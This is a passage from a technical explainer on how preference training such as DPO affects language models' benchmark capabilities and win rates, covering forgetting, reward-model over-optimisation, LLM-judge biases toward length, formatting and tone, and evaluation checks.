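The win rate is the same in all three rows, so it can't tell the evaluator which of them describes the model.

### How training can damage capabilities

The solution above describes ideal training on the prompts in D. Real training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so an update that makes one kind of chat answer more likely can also change how the model does arithmetic. Researchers call the resulting loss of capability forgetting. The KL penalty gives little protection because it is also an average over the prompts in D. A model can stay close to the SFT checkpoint on all of those prompts and still differ greatly from it on others.

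Narrow training prompts make capability loss more likely. If the prompts include no mathematics, the model can get worse at mathematics without losing reward or incurring a penalty.

Over-optimisation instead occurs because the reward model only estimates what people want. If its score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, the best solution raises quality and error equally, so half of the rise in the score comes from error. Actual reward models can be much less accurate than this on text unlike their training data, and hard enough optimisation finds answers that score well mainly because the reward model overrates them.

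Zhu and colleagues showed the effect of optimizing too strongly in an experiment on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They combined its outputs with those of a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, to approximate dividing β by λ. They then trained the original model to match the combination. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 80.2% to 85.2% at λ = 1.5 but fell back to 81.6% at λ = 10. The answers kept getting shorter as λ increased, so the stronger settings may have cut out reasoning that the model needed. Some of the fall could also come from the approximation, which they extrapolated well beyond the two models they started with.

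### Evidence for a loss

MiniCPM-2.4B, a Chinese and English model from 2024, is an early example among small models. Its developers trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback and on their own preference pairs for code and mathematics. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.89 to 7.25, while its average over 11 capability benchmarks fell from 52.3% to 51.6%, which the developers described as an alignment tax. Scores on two tests of knowledge in Chinese fell by about 2.6 points each, and scores on two coding tests rose by about a point. Since UltraFeedback is in English, this pattern looks like an effect of narrow prompts, but the changes are too small to be sure.

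In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues report a much larger loss after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 43,835 helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The general average in the table covers MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K.

| Training pairs | Alignment score | General average |
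| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.64 | 76.86 |
| All | 65.40 | 71.51 |
| Random 5% | 64.80 | 74.77 |
| 5% chosen by the study's own method | 66.25 | 76.00 |

The alignment score is the share of 2,354 held-out pairs on which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Unlike a win rate, it doesn't involve generating or judging answers. Like the similar figures in DPO training logs, it may be a poor guide to what users would prefer. It also tends to favour shorter answers, as does any likelihood score not corrected for length. The original Instruct model scored 45.25 on the harmlessness pairs, below the 50 expected by chance, but this is weak evidence that it tends to write harmful answers.

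The study is therefore good evidence of a capability loss, but it doesn't show a win rate rising while capability falls. The starting model was also Meta's Instruct version, which had already been through preference training, so the loss comes from further preference training on different data.

Most of the loss was on IFEval, which fell from 80.55 to 70.68, and GSM8K, which fell from 84.91 to 76.27. MMLU and ARC-Challenge fell by only 2 to 3 points each. Kim and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tests by likelihood and the others from generated text, so the larger drops on IFEval and GSM8K may partly reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. They attribute the whole loss to forgetting. Checking the saved GSM8K outputs would show how much of the loss is due to forgetting rather than formatting.

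Kim and colleagues have some evidence that points to forgetting. They sorted the pairs into five equal groups by how strongly the starting model favoured one answer, measured by average log-probability per token, and trained a separate model on each group. Training on each of the first four groups lowered general capability by between 0.08 and 0.84 points. Training on the group with the strongest existing preferences lowered it by 3.48 points and also produced the smallest gain in the alignment score. They argue that reversing a strong preference takes large parameter changes, while reinforcing an existing one changes the parameters without teaching the model much.

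### Evidence against a general loss

DPO can also raise benchmark scores. In *Fixing It in Post*, a study mainly comparing SFT datasets, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to three SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each version's average score over 14 benchmarks rose, from 50.3 to 51.9, 51.4 to 53.0 and 51.6 to 53.1.

Between half and three quarters of each gain came from just two benchmarks, IFEval and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The preference data included pairs written specifically for instruction following, which IFEval measures, so a gain there was expected. Both coding scores fell in all three versions, by up to 3.7 points. In the version trained on the Tulu SFT data, GSM8K also fell, from 74.4 to 69.5, even though the harder MATH benchmark rose from 12.3 to 20.9. It would be odd for a model to get better at competition problems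 and worse at school arithmetic, so the GSM8K drop may well come from errors in answer extraction.

Djuhera and colleagues report no win rates for these models. A study from October 2026 does measure both. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, introduce a variant of DPO that adjusts β during training to stop the updates from fading as the model learns the pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback, then ran AlpacaEval 2 and six capability benchmarks. These are some of the Llama results, in percent, with the win rate adjusted for length:

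| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 6.8 | 62.2 | 49.2 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| R-DPO | 19.5 | 60.5 | 39.6 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 65.5 | 54.0 |

DPO and LSC-DPO improved both win rates and benchmark scores. The same was true for Qwen3 8B, where DPO raised the average from 72.6 to 74.1. But on Llama, R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers, had nearly the same win rate as DPO and scored 15 points lower on GSM8K. The summary example similarly showed that models with the same win rate can have very different accuracies. R-DPO didn't lower GSM8K on Qwen3 8B, so the method doesn't always cause this loss.

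Li's study of Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, suggests that the choice of training method matters mostly on the task used for training. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Benchmark | Best method | Worst method | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 58.00% | 38.67% | 19.3 points |
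| MATH | 27.04% | 26.50% | 0.54 points |
| ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande, average | 59.48% | 59.01% | 0.47 points |

The starting model averaged 59.30% on the last three benchmarks, and no method changed that average by more than 0.29 points. Li reports only the trained models' scores on MATH, so the small spread there shows that the methods scored about the same, but not whether training changed the score. SimPO's poor result accounts for much of the 19.3-point spread on GSM8K, which is 8.9 points without it.

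The study is a single-author preprint on one family of models, and Li didn't measure win rates. All the preference pairs came from mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to training on ordinary chat preferences. The three general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Li didn't test instruction following, where Kim and colleagues found their largest loss. The study is decent evidence that light training on mathematics doesn't change multiple-choice knowledge, but weak evidence about anything broader.

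The amount of training might explain some of the disagreement between these studies. All five models below went through DPO.

| Model before DPO | Preference data | Passes over the data | Learning rate | Change in average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF helpfulness | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HH-RLHF helpfulness | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −2.3 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | UltraFeedback, code and maths | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.7 |
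| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K problems | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Tulu | Tulu 3 preference mixture | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +1.6 |

The averages cover different benchmarks, so only the rough pattern is comparable. Kim and colleagues used ten times the learning rate and three times as many passes over the data as Djuhera and colleagues, and found a loss instead of a gain. But MiniCPM had the highest learning rate in the table and lost little, and the data differ in every study. An evaluator shouldn't assume a loss or a gain just because a developer used DPO.

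### Whether small models lose more

A plausible conjecture is that small models forget more, because they have fewer parameters to spare and new learning has to overwrite something. The studies by Kim, Djuhera and Qu and their colleagues report preference training only at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they can't show how the loss changes with size. MiniCPM shows that a small model can lose a little, but there was no larger version to compare it with.

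Li trained the same model family at several sizes and found no sign that the smaller models lost more on general benchmarks. The trained models' scores on these benchmarks were within 0.47 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters and within 0.71 points at 7 billion.

What Li's results do tie to size is performance on the training task. These are the changes in GSM8K accuracy from the starting model, under strict extraction:

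| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | +23.2 | +7.7 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +17.9 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | −3.8 | +10.0 |

SimPO went from worst to best. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Model size is the likelier cause, though, because repeating the 3B runs with LoRA made little difference. Part of the reversal comes from answer format, as the strict and flexible scores showed earlier. Even so, a developer can't assume that the method that tests best on a 1.5B model will also be best at 7B.

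Model size also seems to affect how much preference training raises the win rate. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Zhu and colleagues found that DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.6% to 8.4% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 5.4% to 25.2% at 7 billion. The odds of winning grew by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and 5.9 in the larger one, so the smaller model's lower starting point doesn't fully explain its smaller gain. The two Llama models in the study showed the same pattern. These win rates don't measure how much capability each model gained or lost, though.

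The evidence for over-optimisation isn't specific to small models either. The MATH-500 result shows that it can happen at 1.5 billion parameters, but not that it happens sooner than in larger models. Model family may matter as much as size, since Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen when Kim and colleagues trained both on the same helpfulness pairs.

### When benchmark scores rise and the win rate doesn't

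The easiest way to get the opposite result is to train on answers that a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so M_right is larger than M_wrong by construction, and accuracy on that kind of question should rise. The reward does not favor answers that are clearer or more pleasant to read.

The best method in Li's 1.5B comparison was reinforcement learning of this kind. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 58.0%, while the average on the three general benchmarks barely changed, from 59.30% to 59.48%. Li had set the KL penalty to zero, so the penalty can't have preserved the general scores. Zhu and colleagues also found a gain on mathematics when they compared two 1.5B reasoning models. The model with further reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems scored 85.2% on MATH-500, against 80.2% for the other, and used about a third fewer tokens.

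Neither experiment included a preference test, so it takes a calculation to see what a judge would probably have found. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer whenever exactly one of the two is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. If accuracy goes from A₀ to A₁, the win rate on those questions is

W = 1/2 + (A₁ − A₀)/2

Li's 27-point gain would give a win rate of about 63% on arithmetic problems. If only 5% of the prompts in a general preference test are arithmetic problems and the models are equal on the rest, the overall win rate is 50.7%. By the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting that difference from 50% would take over 40,000 prompts. A large gain on GSM8K is therefore compatible with a nearly even split in the preference test.

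This calculation assumes that training didn't affect the other 95% of prompts. If training also made the model terse or careless in conversation, the win rate would fall below 50%. That is plausible but needs a direct test.

Qu and colleagues report a case in which a preference score fell while capability benchmarks rose, although it didn't involve checkable answers. They ran eight preference-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, all released by other researchers, on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All eight scored below the SFT checkpoint. On the original prompts, the SFT checkpoint scored 26.4% and the DPO version 16.3%. On the hard prompts of version 2.0, they scored 9.2% and 2.3%. Qu and colleagues say the released checkpoints' results on the capability benchmarks were very similar to their main results, in which DPO raised the average.

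Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation because OpenAI has retired the judge that earlier studies used. That is a good reason not to compare the new scores with old ones, but it doesn't explain why every preference-trained model did worse than the SFT checkpoint, since GPT-4.1 judged them all. DPO doesn't always lower Arena-Hard scores. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it raised another Llama model's score from 3.6% to 26.2%. Qu and colleagues' models may have become worse at difficult requests, or GPT-4.1 may penalize something that earlier judges rewarded. Either way, the preference gain on AlpacaEval 2 didn't hold for a different set of prompts and a different judge.

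### Reducing the loss

Training on less data is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. In Kim and colleagues' study, training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced the general loss from 5.35 points to 2.09. The alignment score was only 0.6 points lower than with all the data, a difference of 14 held-out pairs. With the same batch size and number of passes, the smaller set also led to only about 50 parameter updates instead of about 1,000, so the benefit may come from stopping early. If so, a developer could get much of it by saving and testing early checkpoints.

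Kim and colleagues' method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score that goes up if the starting model strongly favours one answer, if the two answers differ a lot in length, or if the wording resembles a collection of general benchmark questions. It then keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The loss on Llama fell to 0.86 points, and the alignment score was slightly higher than with the full dataset.

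BALIGN's advantage over a random sample is less certain. The general averages differ by 1.2 points, and nine HumanEval problems account for 1.1 of those points. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model on harmlessness pairs, BALIGN beat the random sample by only 0.15 points on general capability, although its alignment score was 3.8 points higher. They also tuned the method's settings on questions set aside from the same benchmarks, so a developer interested in other capabilities would have to repeat the tuning. On the helpfulness pairs, most of the capability that BALIGN preserved came from using only 5% of the data, rather than from how it chose that 5%.

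A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT checkpoint but gives up some of the preference gain. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO at several values of β:

| β | Length-adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19.2% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 8.3% |
| 0.80 | 6.6% |

The SFT checkpoint scored 6.8%, so the highest β setting removed the entire gain. A report that DPO caused no loss of capability is not impressive if β was so high that DPO hardly changed the model.

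Mixing in earlier training data, which greatly reduced InstructGPT's alignment tax, deals more directly with forgetting. It adds a term to the objective:

J(π) + γ · E over z of [ log π(z) ]

where z is a piece of the original training text and γ sets the weight of the new term. The objective now includes text outside the preference prompts, so the model pays a price for getting worse at predicting it. The protection extends only to skills that the added text exercises, so a developer worried about arithmetic should include some.

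Weight averaging takes place after training. The developer combines the parameters of the SFT checkpoint and the aligned model,

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_SFT + λ · θ_aligned

and chooses λ between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues list this kind of merging among the existing remedies for forgetting, but they note that most of the work on such remedies has concerned SFT, and their own experiments compare only ways of selecting data.

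Zhu and colleagues mixed the SFT and aligned models' next-token scores instead of their parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate was 3.1% with the SFT scores alone, 12.2% with an equal mixture and 20.5% with the aligned scores alone. The equal mixture kept about half of the preference gain in that model and about a third in the 1.5B Qwen model. It may not recover the same share of a lost capability, because preference and capability could change at different rates. A developer who tries either kind of averaging should run the preference and capability tests at several values of λ, choose one value, and then repeat the preference test on new prompts.

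## When the judge rewards style rather than correctness

If chance, scoring errors and real changes in capability don't explain why a win rate rose while accuracy didn't, the evaluator should check whether the judge is rewarding style. Judges may prefer longer, better formatted or more confident answers even when the content is no better, and preference training can easily teach a model to write that way.

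Yamamoto and Kawahara explain that DPO teaches the model any feature that differs on average between the preferred and the rejected answers. If the preferred answers have bullet points more often, the model learns to use them. In their training data, about two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the preferred ones on the facts, so most pairs differed only in style. Their remedy reverses the style-only pairs and weights them so that their effect on style cancels that of the factual pairs. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, for example, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3.

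A small model can learn to write headings from a few thousand preference pairs, but it can't learn most of the facts it lacks from them. It is also wrong more often than a larger model, so more of the judge's comparisons are between two wrong answers. Suppose two checkpoints are equally accurate and make their errors independently. Suppose also that the judge picks the correct answer whenever exactly one is correct, and otherwise picks the aligned model's more polished answer 80% of the time.

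| Accuracy of both checkpoints | Aligned model's win rate | Share of its wins with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 75% | 1% |

A polished style raises the win rate whether the models are accurate or not. When they are accurate, nearly all the winning answers are also correct, so users may well be better off. But almost half of the winning answers from inaccurate models are wrong, and a confident tone makes the errors harder to notice.

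A real judge will sometimes pick a wrong answer over a right one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' verbose answers are often less accurate than their concise ones, and that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

### What Feuer and colleagues found

Feuer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured world knowledge and preference scores for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They compared SFT checkpoints with versions that had also gone through DPO on UltraFeedback. The world knowledge score averages results on benchmarks with known answers, and the preference score comes from Arena-Hard.

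| SFT data | World knowledge, before and after DPO | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 25.5, 24.5 | 4.3, 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6, 21.8 | 18.0, 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2, 21.4 | 9.2, 13.8 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled while its knowledge score fell, so better knowledge can't explain the preference gain. Style may not account for all of it, because the model's score on safety benchmarks also rose by 5 points.

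To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues kept Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and its GPT-4 opponent but rewrote the judge's instructions. They asked it to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justify each comparison, and then give an overall verdict. They also told it not to favour longer answers. The table gives the correlation between each criterion's score and the overall score across the tested models, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

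| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than they should. The correlations don't establish this, because the same judge wrote all six verdicts in one response, and a general impression of the answer could have influenced every rating (a halo effect).

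The paper's appendices contain some evidence of a halo effect. The judge's instructions defined good style as varied and creative, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. But the sample answer from the top-scoring model, Magpie with DPO, opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists, and ends with a summary and "Good luck!". The style and overall scores matched almost perfectly, so this model must also have scored near the top for style, and the style score probably did not measure style as the instructions defined it.

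A factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o also implies a correlation of about 0.81 between the verdicts on correctness and style. That is high for criteria the judge was told not to mix, although good answers are often good on both. Asking about each criterion in a separate call would be a better test.

The interventions are stronger evidence because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers and looked only at the resulting score. Each of the four interventions altered all of the Magpie model's answers in a different way. GPT-4o mini did three of the rewrites, with instructions to leave the facts alone, and the researchers did the fourth by changing one salient fact in each answer. To save money, they also used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The last column shows how each loss would change a score of 40.

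| Change to every answer | Loss | Score, starting from 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 36.8 |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| As concise as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6 |

The published samples are a reason for some caution about the 13% and the 63%. One prompt asked how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The "wrong" version changed only one line near the end of a long answer, advising the user not to format the data consistently. This is bad advice, but a careful human judge might not mark the answer down much either. The concise version kept the recommended software but left out some of the explanation, such as what each PDF tool is for. The rewriting prompt had asked for "helpful tips" to be removed, so part of the 63% may be a penalty for missing content.

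The sarcastic version is easier to interpret. Most people would dislike it too, but it's hard to defend a judge that deducts nearly the whole score for a rude tone and only an eighth for a false statement.

Stylistic additions don't always raise a model's score. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to another model's answers, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

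### Whether newer judges are better

GPT-4o mini, the judge in the interventions, is not good at spotting errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 answer pairs labeled for objective correctness. GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, agreed on about 96%. A planted error would probably lower a model's win rate much more if one of them were the judge, but the interventions would have to be repeated to confirm this.

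Recently released models can still be weak judges. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, scored only 69.6%, and Qwen 3 8B scored 64.5%. An evaluator on a small budget is likely to choose a judge like these.

The evidence on length is harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench answers for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead paired answers with padded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no substance. It also compared the same content with and without markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and lists. An unbiased judge would call all of these pairs ties. Soumik's score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer (or formatted) answer minus the share on which it picked the other. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21.

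| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies gave the judge different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. A correlation across ordinary answers is also a poor test of bias, because it doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers in a set are slightly worse, a judge biased toward length can still show no correlation. The near-zero correlations are still odd, because people also tend to prefer longer answers, and these judges agreed with people on about four fifths of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference.

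Soumik's padded pairs are the better design, but there were only 50 of them, so Claude's −0.12 may be due to chance. The preference for markdown is much larger and appears in models from three companies. In a small check by one author, two people who looked at 30 of the markdown pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it much more often, between 73% and 97% of the time.

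Reward models can even prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to GSM8K problems from a concise and a verbose option. AllenAI's Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters was right 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older type of model, had the opposite bias and was right 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. An evaluator correcting for length bias therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar judge favours longer answers.

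Tone is harder to separate from content. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists how well various attributes of an answer predict judges' choices. Assertiveness came first at 64.9%, but adding qualifications predicted the choice almost as well, at 64.6%. Formatting was at 61.2% and verbosity at 58.7%. Assertiveness and qualifications may both be more common in fuller answers, so the list doesn't show that a confident tone by itself makes judges prefer an answer.

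### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. The length-adjusted win rates in the studies by Qu and Zhu and their colleagues are of this kind. The method starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh( (length of tested answer − length of opponent's answer) / s ) + ψ · γ_x )

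Here θ is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent, φ is the effect of length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term lets the advantage vary between prompts. In it, γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the opponent, and ψ is how much the tested model's advantage depends on that difficulty. The tanh function flattens for large differences, so doubling an already long answer adds little to the length effect.

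After fitting the regression, the evaluator drops the length term and averages what remains:

W_LC = average over prompts of σ( θ + ψ · γ_x )

In an example with three prompts, θ = 0.10, φ = 0.80 and ψ = 0.50. The tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer on the first prompt, two standard deviations longer on the second, and the same length on the third.

| Prompt | Length difference | γ_x | Length term | Predicted win rate | At equal length |
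| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.77 | 66% | 48% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Average | | | | 63% | 52% |

A 63% win rate becomes 52%, so most of the apparent gain came with the extra length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be concise or detailed. With the ordinary win rate, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Length control helped much less for Alpaca 7B, the only clearly small model in the comparison. Its win rate went from 2.0% (concise) to 2.9% (detailed) without length control and from 4.5% to 6.8% with it, so the detailed version was still about 1.5 times as likely to win. These scores are so low that they may not mean much, which is another reason to avoid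 a strong opponent.

A developer could also game the adjustment by shortening answers to prompts that the model handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and removes them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length.

To compare an SFT checkpoint with an aligned model, the evaluator can fit the same regression without the prompt term γ_x, because AlpacaEval estimates that term from the results of many models and this comparison has only two. The adjustment works only if the two models' answer lengths overlap. If the aligned model's answer is longer on almost every prompt, the data contain hardly any pairs of equal length, and the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation. The regression also does not adjust for markdown or tone unless the evaluator adds terms for them.

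### Whether people are right to prefer longer answers

Longer answers are often better, as a worked solution is for someone learning arithmetic. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. It finds that length affects the verdict through the amount of information. If that information is useful, removing the effect of length also removes some quality.

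Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, acknowledges that its own adjustment for style has the same problem. Explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression on existing votes can't show how much each contributed to a win. Separating the two would require an experiment that changes length and leaves everything else alone.

People also seem to favor long answers less than language-model judges do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the length bias was 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for human judges. If the biases are similar for written answers, people share about three quarters of the language-model judges' preference for length.

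The best correction would therefore keep as much of the length effect as people show. In the three-prompt example, if people's preference for length were half as strong as the judge's, φ would be 0.40 and the win rate 58%. Without human labels, the evaluator can't know the right value, but the ordinary and length-controlled win rates (63% and 52%) give a range that contains it if people prefer longer answers at least a little and no more than the judge does. It makes sense to report both win rates, along with the average length of each model's answers.

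### A small model trained on three tones

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025), two students on the Stanford reinforcement learning course, tested tone directly in *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT, then trained four versions of it with DPO. One version used the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. For the other three, they used Gemma 3 12B to rewrite the preferred answers in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic tone, meaning to preserve their content, and left the rejected answers unchanged.

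A reward model compared each version with the base model on 50 prompts. The students also ran five benchmarks: MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions, QuAC (questions in a conversation) and HellaSwag.

| Version | Win rate against base model | BoolQ | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 82% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 82% | 60.0% | 49.4% |
| DPO, authoritative | 54% | 65.0% | 48.8% |
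| DPO, persuasive | 40% | 71.0% | 51.2% |
| DPO, sycophantic | 26% | 63.0% | 49.0% |

The win rates moved by up to 56 points, while the benchmark averages moved by less than 3. The persuasive version scored almost the same as the SFT checkpoint on benchmarks but won half as often. Chance can't account for that gap in win rates, because the Wilson intervals don't overlap (28% to 54% for the persuasive version and 69% to 90% for the SFT checkpoint). The benchmark differences could easily be noise, since the BoolQ scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions.

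The students' summary gives a different impression by reporting that accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.30 in the authoritative version. Those figures are actually the share of other versions that each version beat across the benchmarks. When six versions have nearly equal scores, a drop of two or three points can move one from near the top to near the bottom.

None of the tones raised the win rate, so the project doesn't show a judge rewarding style. The sycophantic answers were so extreme that they hardly addressed the question. When a user asked how to apply a Python function to a list, the model named the right function but surrounded it with praise and said "You're absolutely right", although the user hadn't claimed anything. A second judge, GPT-4o mini, graded answers to 200 prompts and also ranked the SFT checkpoint first and the sycophantic version last.

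The authoritative version also ranked the right answer higher in 86% of the held-out training pairs, more than any other version, but it won only 54% of comparisons. It had learned the preferences in its training data well, but those preferences differed from the judge's.

The results can't isolate the effect of tone. Training on the three rewritten datasets used only 100 steps and a much lower β than training on the ordinary one, and Gemma's rewriting may have changed more than the tone. Training on neutral rewrites by Gemma, with the same settings as for the other rewrites, would have been a good control. The project does show that style can lower a small model's win rate while its benchmark scores barely change.

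### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest check is to compare the answers' average length and the share that contain headings or lists. If these are about the same for both checkpoints, length and formatting can't explain much of the win rate. If they differ, the evaluator can strip the markdown from both sets of answers with a short program and have the judge compare the same pairs again. If the win rate then falls from 64% to 53%, most of the original lead over 50% came from formatting.

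Length needs more care because shortening an answer can remove content, as it did in Feuer and colleagues' experiment. It is safer to compare only answers of similar length, which is the idea behind AdapAlpaca, from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. The evaluator can sample several answers per prompt from each checkpoint and keep a pair whose lengths are within, say, 10% of each other. Some prompts will have no such pair, and the remaining prompts may not be typical of the full set. If only 120 of 500 prompts remain, the test can reliably detect only a true win rate of about 63% or more.

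For prompts with a known answer, the evaluator can give the judge that answer. This matters most for weaker judges like GPT-4o mini, which do badly when they have to work out the answer themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave all their judges the correct answer and found that reducing the amount of reasoning did not change accuracy or leniency, so this check can run with little compute.

It is even better to label correctness separately. A program or a judge with the reference answer marks each answer on its own, in a different call from the preference comparison, so that a halo effect can't carry over from one to the other. The evaluator then sorts the preference results by which answers were correct. Here is an invented example with 300 prompts:

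| Which answer is correct | Prompts | Aligned model wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 90 | 63 (70%) |
| Only the aligned model's | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Only the SFT checkpoint's | 45 | 14 (31%) |
| Neither | 120 | 84 (70%) |

The aligned model wins 67% of the time, although each checkpoint is right on 45% of prompts. Of its 201 wins, 98 are for wrong answers. When only one answer is correct, the judge picks it 89% of the time if it is the aligned model's but only 69% of the time if it is the SFT checkpoint's, so something other than correctness is helping the aligned model. The aligned model also wins 70% of the pairs where both answers are correct, which may reflect a real improvement in presentation. It wins 70% of the pairs where both are wrong too, but those wins are worth very little to a user who wants the right answer.

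A second judge from another family helps only if it has different biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 come from different companies, but both strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's test, so their agreement wouldn't rule out a formatting effect. GPT-4o would have been a more useful second judge for ruling that out, even though it was worse at spotting errors. Before choosing a second judge, the evaluator can test each candidate judge on about 50 pairs of responses with the same content but different formatting.

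Better instructions can also help. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and reason step by step before giving a verdict, and showed them the answers in both orders. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the smaller gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The best combination agreed with people only 71% of the time, counting ties.

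## Why benchmarks that agree on many models can disagree on two checkpoints

In studies of many models, those with higher benchmark scores often also win more preference comparisons. These models differ mainly in general ability, which affects both scores. An SFT checkpoint and the aligned model made from it differ only in preference training, which can move the two scores in opposite directions. For example, the Arena-Hard score of Feuer and colleagues' Magpie model more than doubled after DPO, while its knowledge score fell.

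### Four sizes, before and after training

Suppose a developer puts four sizes of a model through preference training and tests each one before and after, with win rates measured against a fixed opponent.

| Parameters | Accuracy, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 35%, 34% | 6%, 10% |
| 1.5B | 48%, 45% | 14%, 20% |
| 3B | 58%, 56% | 24%, 29% |
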